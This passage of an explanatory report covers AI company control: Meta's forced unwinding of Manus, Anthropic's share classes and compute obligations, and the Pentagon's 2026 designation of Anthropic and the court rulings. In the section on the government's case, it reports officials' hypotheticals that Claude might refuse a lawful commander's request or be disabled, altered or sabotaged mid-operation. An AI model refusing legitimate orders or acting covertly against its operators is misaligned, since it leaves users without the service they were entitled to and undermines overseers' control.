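| Banned AI investments | More sensitive systems, defined by use and training compute | Any AI system, including agent software |

Rhodium Group attributes the flat ban to the pace of AI progress, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single computing threshold. The simpler rule would also stop an agent company from arguing that it is exempt because it uses someone else's model.

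The proposal would also make it harder for companies to escape the rules by moving abroad. In January, Skadden doubted that the act's own changes to the definition of a covered company would matter much (*US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026). The Treasury's draft goes further and would cover a company anywhere in the world if a Chinese citizen or organisation can direct its management, or if its main business activities are in China. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably wants to prevent a repeat of the Manus case. Under this wording, Manus would probably still have counted as Chinese after its move, as long as its founders were Chinese citizens and ran the company. It is less clear how the ban would treat a complete takeover like Meta's, which was supposed to end Chinese ownership.

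The public can comment on the proposal until December 7, 2026, so the details may change.

### How China reached a company in Singapore

China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026, days after Meta completed the purchase. In March, regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks. The authorities later barred both men from leaving the country, according to five unnamed people cited in KSL's article.

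On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, banned foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected. The order was one sentence long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the commission had acted under China's system for reviewing foreign investments for security risks. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, explains that measures from 2021 let officials review any direct or indirect foreign investment that may affect national security, in defence or in broadly defined "important sectors" such as information technology. Officials can review deals that nobody reported, and they can attach conditions to a deal or prohibit it.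 O'Melveny says China had never before used the measures to reverse a completed deal.

The security review suited Chinese officials' purpose better than the other laws available, because it let them act quickly and explain almost nothing. They could have used controls on technology exports and data transfers to investigate Manus, but not to undo a change of ownership. A competition review would have taken longer, and the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

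China took the unusual step of treating an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" and not to a particular legal entity, which suggests that officials looked past the company's registration. According to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, China based its claim to jurisdiction on the company's remaining connections to the country, such as its founders, the origins of its technology, its data and its know-how.

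CFIUS's authority does not extend this far. If it worked as China's review did in this case, it could stop a French company from buying a Singaporean startup because American engineers had founded the startup in California and later moved it abroad.

Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but there is no public sign that it challenged the order in court, so China's legal theory is untested. China's motives are also uncertain. Officials may simply have wanted to keep AI talent and technology in the country, but The Decoder reported that observers also saw the order as a bargaining chip before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

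### Undoing the purchase

By the time of the order, Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices and Meta had built Manus's technology into its own products. Lawyers for the two companies had to work out which "Chinese assets" they were supposed to restore.

Meta started by separating the two companies' computer systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that from the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Meta told employees in a memo to move existing projects onto its own systems and not to start new ones on Manus.

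Someone also had to buy the company back from Meta, and the founders first tried to raise $1 billion to do so. Later in June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a $2 billion plan by early investors, including HSG, ZhenFund and the Chinese internet company Tencent. According to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026), Tencent was in talks by July to take the largest stake but did not plan to take control.

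The separation also affected customers. On August 11 Manus announced that it would delete everything "certain users" had created since Meta bought the company. They had until August 23 to back up their work. Manus said it had to do this to comply with regulations in some parts of the world, but did not say which. On September 1, just over four months after the order, Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founding team would continue to lead it. Users who had made backups could restore them.

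Manus's annualised revenue reportedly grew from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. The deal reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). The price Meta received for Manus does not appear to be public, but if it was close to the planned $2 billion, Meta missed out on a doubling of the company's value within months.

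It is much harder to tell whether Meta gave back everything it had gained. Neither company has publicly explained what happened to the Manus code in Meta's products. Meta's engineers also had about five months to study how Manus worked before the separation began, and no order could remove anything they learned.

Where the company will be based is also unsettled. Manus was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could be a step toward a share listing in Hong Kong. A person familiar with the plans said the listing process would not begin before 2027.

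### What each government could control

The American rules apply mainly to investors. The Treasury could fine an American firm for making a banned investment or force it to sell its stake, but it could not stop Manus from replacing Benchmark's money with Tencent's. The US might have had more leverage through Manus's suppliers, because the agent depends on Western models and losing them would have forced Manus to rebuild its product around other models. There is no public sign that officials tried this.

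China had no such power over Benchmark, and it was unclear how it could enforce an order against Meta and a company in Singapore. Its power over the founders was much clearer, because although Manus had moved its offices and legal home, its two most important people were in China and could not leave.

The travel ban alone did not stop the takeover. Manus staff kept working with Meta during the ban, and the companies began to separate only after the April order. But the ban gave the founders a strong personal reason to cooperate. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a summary by the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞. Regulators had also told Manus that they would not interfere with its business once it had separated from Meta. It is not clear whether the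 founders have since left China.

Since September 15, 2026, China's border rules have let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to the Associated Press's *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

The Manus case shows how governments can control investment in an AI company. It also suggests that a lab could not count on escaping its home government by moving abroad, at least if that government can detain or restrict its founders. Ben Chester Cheong, a law lecturer in Singapore quoted by KSL, expects Chinese companies to keep moving there but thinks they may have to show that their managers, research, data and intellectual property have moved too. The case is not evidence about whether a lab can keep a safety commitment, because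 neither government is known to have asked Manus to change one.

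## Anthropic's shareholders, computing contracts and voting structure

Owning a large part of Anthropic gives an investor very little control over it. Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of the shares, but neither can vote on who sits on the board. A government that wanted to put pressure on Anthropic through them would have to use their other ties to the lab. The two companies rent it computing power, lend it money and sell its models to their own customers.

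### The flotation and the stakes of Amazon and Google

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering at $83 a share. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The total exceeded the $81.3 billion first announced because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. A separate private sale of non-voting shares brought in $26 billion.

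Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading opened at $111.50 a share, which briefly took the value above $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Shortly before going public, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final figures are probably slightly lower, because Anthropic sold more shares than the projection assumed. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion.

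Most of that value comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price. In the spring of 2026, Google added about $10 billion of non-voting shares to its holding and Amazon about $5 billion. Google then agreed to buy roughly another $10 billion in the private sale that accompanied the flotation.

Amazon and Google have agreed to limits on how much of Anthropic they can own. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a prospectus analysis that lists a bot as co-author, puts the caps at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps would not stop either from owning more. They may exist mainly for the investors' benefit, for instance to avoid accounting or competition rules that apply to larger holdings. Amazon's projected stake is above its cap, so Amazon may have waived it, or the contract may measure ownership differently.

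Amazon and Google own such large stakes in Anthropic that they have a strong interest in how its disputes with the government turn out. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $22 billion on paper. Amazon therefore has good reason to defend Anthropic, but it also has reason to want Anthropic to give way quickly in any dispute that frightens other investors.

### The five classes of share

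Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
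| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the seven together own roughly 9% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

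The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile shareholder would need years to replace them all, and the Trust would still choose most of them.

Employees have a smaller role in voting. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans to give them a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

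### If Amazon wanted a safety rule dropped

Suppose Anthropic refuses to let its models control fully autonomous weapons, and Amazon, worried about its own federal contracts, wants the lab to drop this limit. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares. If it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer, they would convert to Class A shares, which the buyer could vote. But the founders could still outvote all Class A shareholders combined.

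Shareholders would not normally decide such a question anyway, because Anthropic's managers set the limits on how customers use its models and the board supervises the managers. The Trust elects most of the board and the founders' share normally decides the other seats, so no director would owe a seat to Amazon. Amazon would also find it hard to argue that the directors must put profit first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose.

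Amazon would therefore have to persuade the managers, and above all the founders. If Dario Amodei agreed to drop the limit, the trustees could not restore it directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could replace the directors they had elected with people who would either insist on the limit or look for a new chief executive. This would take time, and the founders and employees might overrule the Trust before it had finished.

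If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so public investors could influence the result. Amazon would still have no say as long as it kept its Class N shares.

So the structure protects a safety rule well against shareholders if the founders want to keep it, but much less well against the founders themselves. The founders are therefore also the obvious people for a government to press, since an official who could persuade most of the seven would not need to work through Amazon.

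### Doubts about the Trust

Long before the flotation, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. Amazon and Google were a particular worry because outsiders could not tell how much their holdings would count in a stockholder vote on the Trust.

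According to the prospectus, Amazon and Google generally cannot vote, and public investors cannot outvote the founders. The remaining concern is that the founders and employees could ally, because in Mowshowitz's reading they can together overrule the Trust. Some check on the trustees is reasonable, since they choose their own successors and no one could otherwise stop them from running the company badly. Employees may also care more about safety than outside shareholders do. But they own stock too, and might side with managers against trustees whose caution threatened its value.

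Shortly before the flotation, loops (2026) examined the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

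According to the same analysis, a more practical weakness was that the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats at the time but had left one empty. The board therefore had three Trust directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. It is unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived the flotation, but the trustees could gain a majority by filling the empty seat.

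Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In October its four members were the global-health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national-security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. None of the six is known mainly for work on AI safety. Their job is arguably to supervise the company's experts, not to replace them, and people who have run large institutions may be better at standing up to a chief executive. But they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a technical risk is serious.

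Even clear legal powers may not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The Trust's directors could face the same threat if they removed a popular chief executive, particularly since several of Anthropic's investors run AI labs and could hire its staff.

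### How the Trust differs from a proxy board

Unusually, both Anthropic's trustees and the proxy holders at a defence contractor such as Leonardo DRS have power over a company without a financial stake in it, while its investors have little say.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, proxy holders need the Defense Department's approval and must put the US national interest first. The trustees elect their own successors, serve one-year terms, and are responsible for seeing that the company balances profit against its public purpose. If the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop a limit on military use, the trustees could decide that the limit served humanity better than the contract did.

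The trustees only choose directors and give advice, so they have less power over the company than proxy holders do. Founders who disagree with the trustees run the company from day to day.

The Trust also has ties to the government. Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Like the former officials among DRS's proxy holders, they may be slow to see the government as a threat to the company.

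### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's suppliers have more leverage over it than its shareholders do. By November 10, 2026, the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30.

The table shows the main cloud agreements. The figures for the three hyperscalers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, come from Zinner.

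| Supplier | Agreed spending | Period | How the agreement can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
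| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the three hyperscalers these minimums no matter how little capacity it uses. It also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on additional Google TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in the $900.9 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn reported that, as of June 2026, they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, although the company was trying to move more of them onto multi-year deals with fixed minimums. Amodei has said that Anthropic must commit to computers years in advance, without knowing how much they will earn. He plans around a low-growth scenario, close to the worst 10% of outcomes, so that the company can still pay its bills if demand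 is lower than expected. A political dispute that drove customers away would use up some of that safety margin.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying its computing bills if it paused training because a new model seemed dangerous. It could use some of the idle computers to serve customers instead, but only if demand for its existing models was high enough.

Several suppliers also lend to Anthropic, with conditions. In March 2026 Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing. This amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares at the flotation. Anthropic has to meet revenue targets to get some of the money, and Google can delay it if Anthropic misses them. A government campaign that cut Anthropic's sales could therefore also cut off a source of cash. Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past.

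Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity it takes under their commercial agreements. Anthropic thus receives more money as it becomes more dependent on Amazon. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans, and can choose to recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of those agreements.

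### Sales through the hyperscalers' platforms

Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue, or roughly $14.6 billion, through cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, so it may have stopped growing, but the dollar amount has kept rising quickly.

The marketplace operator bills the customer and passes the payment on to Anthropic after taking a fee. Anthropic may therefore have a weaker relationship with these customers than with its direct customers. If an operator removed Claude from its marketplace, customers would have to sign a new contract to keep using Claude, and might need their security staff to approve a new supplier. Some would probably choose another model on the same platform instead.

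A hyperscaler could also take milder steps than removing Claude, such as listing a new Claude model late or promoting its own models ahead of Claude. If officials had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the hyperscaler could easily justify no longer offering Claude to government customers.

### Losing one supplier

SpaceXAI is the supplier Anthropic could lose most easily. Anthropic expects to be using all the agreed capacity by December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceXAI gave notice on each agreement as soon as it could, the capacity would be gone by the end of June 2027.

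Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceXAI stopped supplying it, Anthropic would have a few months to replace computing worth nearly as much as everything it used that quarter. It could spend the money it had been paying SpaceXAI, but it might not find enough chips. It would probably have to slow the training of new models, limit how much customers could use Claude, or both. The government could cause this just by persuading SpaceXAI, which has large federal contracts and its own rival AI lab, to use a right it already has under its contract with Anthropic.

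Losing Amazon would be slower and messier. If Amazon stopped supplying computers, it would presumably be in breach of contract, and Anthropic could end the agreement and stop owing the minimum payments, which average $11 billion a year. Anthropic would lose less computing than if it lost SpaceXAI, at least judging by these minimum figures. But it would have to move work from Amazon's Trainium chips to other chips, and it would probably lose sales.

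The split of marketplace revenue among the three hyperscalers is not public. If half of it came through Amazon, about 22% of Anthropic's revenue would be at risk, or $3.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter 2026 rate. If half of those customers then bought Claude elsewhere, the company would lose about $1.9 billion a quarter. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the flotation, so it could survive the loss of Amazon if the other suppliers stayed.

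Anthropic has prepared for such problems by using four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns each job to suitable chips at different cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company spent years building this system, which lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

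These precautions work best against commercial problems, such as a late data centre or a supplier that wants its chips back. They protect much less against pressure from the US government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all American companies with federal customers, and all are subject to the same export rules. Officials could press them all at once, and each would have less reason to resist if it saw its competitors giving in.

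Anthropic plans to run more of its own computers through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment. The five-year leases total $125.2 billion, and the chip company Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion to help finance the plan. Anthropic would not need a competitor's permission to use these machines, but it would still depend on landlords and lenders.

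### What the prospectus warns investors about

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its relationship with the hyperscalers as "multifaceted and complex" and warns that they could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. It also warns that they may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any of this has happened. But the warning is consistent with what the FTC found in the companies' internal documents. An investor can also take what it learns to the government, as Amazon did in June 2026.

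According to Nolan, the risk factors also cover the dispute with the Pentagon. Investors in the IPO therefore knew that one of the company's safety commitments had already brought it into conflict with the government. The strong demand for shares suggests that the commitment has not made it hard to raise capital, though investors may have expected the dispute to end.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its AI research. These statements make a fast pace easier to defend to its shareholders than a pause.

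Anthropic's public listing has given officials another way to show displeasure. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever after the independent board of its ice-cream brand Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, a case that Fortune compared with Anthropic's Trust. State pension funds can now buy and sell Anthropic's shares too. They could not outvote the founders, and sales on that scale would hardly affect a company worth $1.5 trillion. A much larger sell-off could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It could also reduce the value of employees' shares, which might turn some staff against the policy that prompted the sales.

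## The Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic and the response of its investors

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told every company that does business with the US military to stop doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power, its largest sales channels and the backing of its biggest strategic investors.

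Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. There is no public sign that it has since dropped either limit.

### The two limits and the February deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, including many undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

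Anthropic had already loosened its rules for military customers, letting them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked it to remove all remaining limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the limits in ordinary bargaining with an important customer, before anyone made a threat.

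Amodei gave practical reasons for keeping the other two. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, a concern that a promise to obey the law would not settle.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Threatening both was odd, because using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while a designation would imply that it was a danger.

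Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on the two uses and that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban.

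### How the formal designations differed from the ban

Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. It was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had used two separate laws, and neither was nearly as broad as his public statement.

| Action | What it restricted | What the law treats as a risk | Result in court |
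|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's statement of February 27 | All business between Anthropic and any military contractor | The government cited no law for this ban | A California judge ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 of title 10 | Anthropic's part in contracts for sensitive military computer systems | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
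| Exclusion under section 4713 of title 41 | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude both to write software for a Pentagon contract and to answer questions from airline customers. The formal designations would require it to stop using Claude only for the contract, while Hegseth's statement would require it to stop both uses. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it told customers that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

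The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Why the broad ban threatened Anthropic through its investors

The formal designations put Anthropic's military business at risk. The broad ban also put its suppliers at risk, because every large US cloud company has military customers. "Commercial activity" would clearly cover renting out computers and selling Claude through a cloud marketplace. It would probably also cover new loans and share purchases, but it was unclear whether investors could keep their existing shares.

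Anthropic's use of several cloud providers would not have helped much, because the same order applied to all of them.

CFIUS has no power over Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but Hegseth's ban could have forced the two companies apart without a review or a presidential finding. The judge in California called the ban a "secondary boycott", an attempt to hurt one company by making others refuse to deal with it. She also noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed. A contractor that lost work this way might never be able to prove why.

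### An illustration: Amazon's choice under the ban

The table compares what Amazon would have had at risk with Anthropic and with the military if the Pentagon had enforced the ban and Amazon had to choose between them. The Anthropic figures are for Amazon's stake and cloud agreement, and come from the prospectus. The military figure is the $9 billion ceiling on the Pentagon's joint cloud contract of December 2022, which runs through mid-2028 and is shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

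| | If Amazon dropped Anthropic | If Amazon defied the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at risk | At least $11 billion a year in payments for computing | At most about $1.6 billion a year, if Amazon won all the work under the joint contract |
| Investment at risk | A stake worth about $220 billion at the November offer price | None directly |
| Main omissions | Marketplace fees, and money from renting the same computers to someone else | Other military and intelligence contracts, and sales to defence contractors |

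If a break with Amazon reduced Anthropic's value by a quarter, Amazon would lose about $55 billion of its $220 billion stake on paper. While chips remained scarce, Amazon could rent other customers many of the computers Anthropic had used, so it would lose less than $11 billion a year in sales.

The military figure is too low, perhaps by a lot, because the joint contract is only part of Amazon's Pentagon sales, which the company does not report separately. The government could also retaliate in other ways, such as through export licences or competition policy. Still, Amazon's military sales would have to exceed $11 billion a year for their loss to reduce its revenue as much as losing Anthropic's minimum payments would.

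These figures are from late 2026. When Hegseth announced the ban in February, Amazon's stake was worth much less and the ten-year computing agreement had not started, so the comparison exaggerates what Amazon had to lose at the time. But Amazon already had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, which gave it good reason to avoid a complete break.

It also had a less damaging option than either choice in the table, which was to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, continue selling it to everyone else and say as little as possible about the dispute.

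### What the investors did

In early March, Amazon, Google and Microsoft decided to keep offering Claude to customers for work outside defence. They followed the formal designations but not the broader ban, which no court had yet blocked. This probably helped Anthropic more than any public statement could have, because its customers outside defence could keep buying Claude where they already did.

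Investors were more anxious in private. Amodei discussed the dispute with some of them, and some pressed the company to calm it. At the meeting with Hegseth that Albergotti reported, Amazon's Andy Jassy may have defended Anthropic or simply tried to keep Amazon out of the dispute.

No investor is publicly known to have asked Anthropic to drop either limit. However, the Pentagon's stated condition for ending the dispute was that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, so an investor who urged Anthropic to settle may have been implicitly asking for a concession. An investor could also have meant something much milder, such as fewer interviews and a more conciliatory tone. Public accounts do not show which was meant.

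Technology companies objected collectively in an industry letter on March 4, which allowed them to defend a principle without any one company confronting the Pentagon alone. TechNet and three similar trade associations later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Google employees also filed one in a personal capacity, but neither Google nor Amazon filed one under its own name.

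A separate group of investors acted more openly. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from "values-led" investors and others, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the American Federation of Teachers. The docket does not show whether any of them owned shares in Anthropic, and none had leverage over the lab comparable to Amazon's.

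Google and Amazon also bought more Anthropic shares in the spring. By then a court had probably removed the immediate danger of the broad ban, so the purchases do not show what either company would have done if the Pentagon had enforced it.

The government pressed Anthropic directly as a customer and indirectly through its suppliers and investors. The indirect pressure made investors nervous but led to no known change in the two limits.

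### The government's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also argued that AI models are hard to inspect, so the Pentagon could be relying on a "black box" with hidden biases.

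Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

The government can reasonably worry without proving bad intentions. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can be dangerous even if the supplier never plans sabotage. For example, Claude might be helping a commander respond to a missile attack and refuse a lawful request because its training makes it treat the request as an attempt at autonomous killing. The commander would be in the same trouble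 whether the refusal was deliberate or a mistake.

Another argument rests on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI lab. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made this case in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, and that the military needs full access to models it builds into sensitive systems.

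These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but weaker reasons for telling Anthropic's other customers and suppliers to stop doing business with it, especially since Amodei had offered to help with a transition. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules might not keep Claude out of products supplied by subcontractors. That concern could justify barring Claude from those products at every level of the supply chain, but not banning all business with Anthropic.

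### The August ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's statement and the designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26. After a hearing in July, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

Lin's central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. A public agency can normally choose its suppliers, but it cannot punish a company for criticising it. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and on a memo in which Michael treated the company's conduct in the press as a reason to see it as more dangerous. Officials had also known about the limits for two years, but did not suggest they were a security risk until the argument became public.

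The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Lin found the technical case just as weak. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not see, change or switch off the copies of Claude running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can update Claude only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not dispute this. It stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin noted that this could be true of almost any software supplier.

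She also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to respond before a serious penalty. Michael's memo contained a basic misunderstanding of how Claude worked, which Anthropic could have corrected if officials had shown it the memo first.

Finally, the judge ruled that the designation broke Section 3252, the law that was supposed to authorise it. That law covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had not properly considered milder measures and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity.

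Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from another company, so a lab can still lose the government's business after winning such a case.

### The September ruling in Washington

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under section 4713. The court ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

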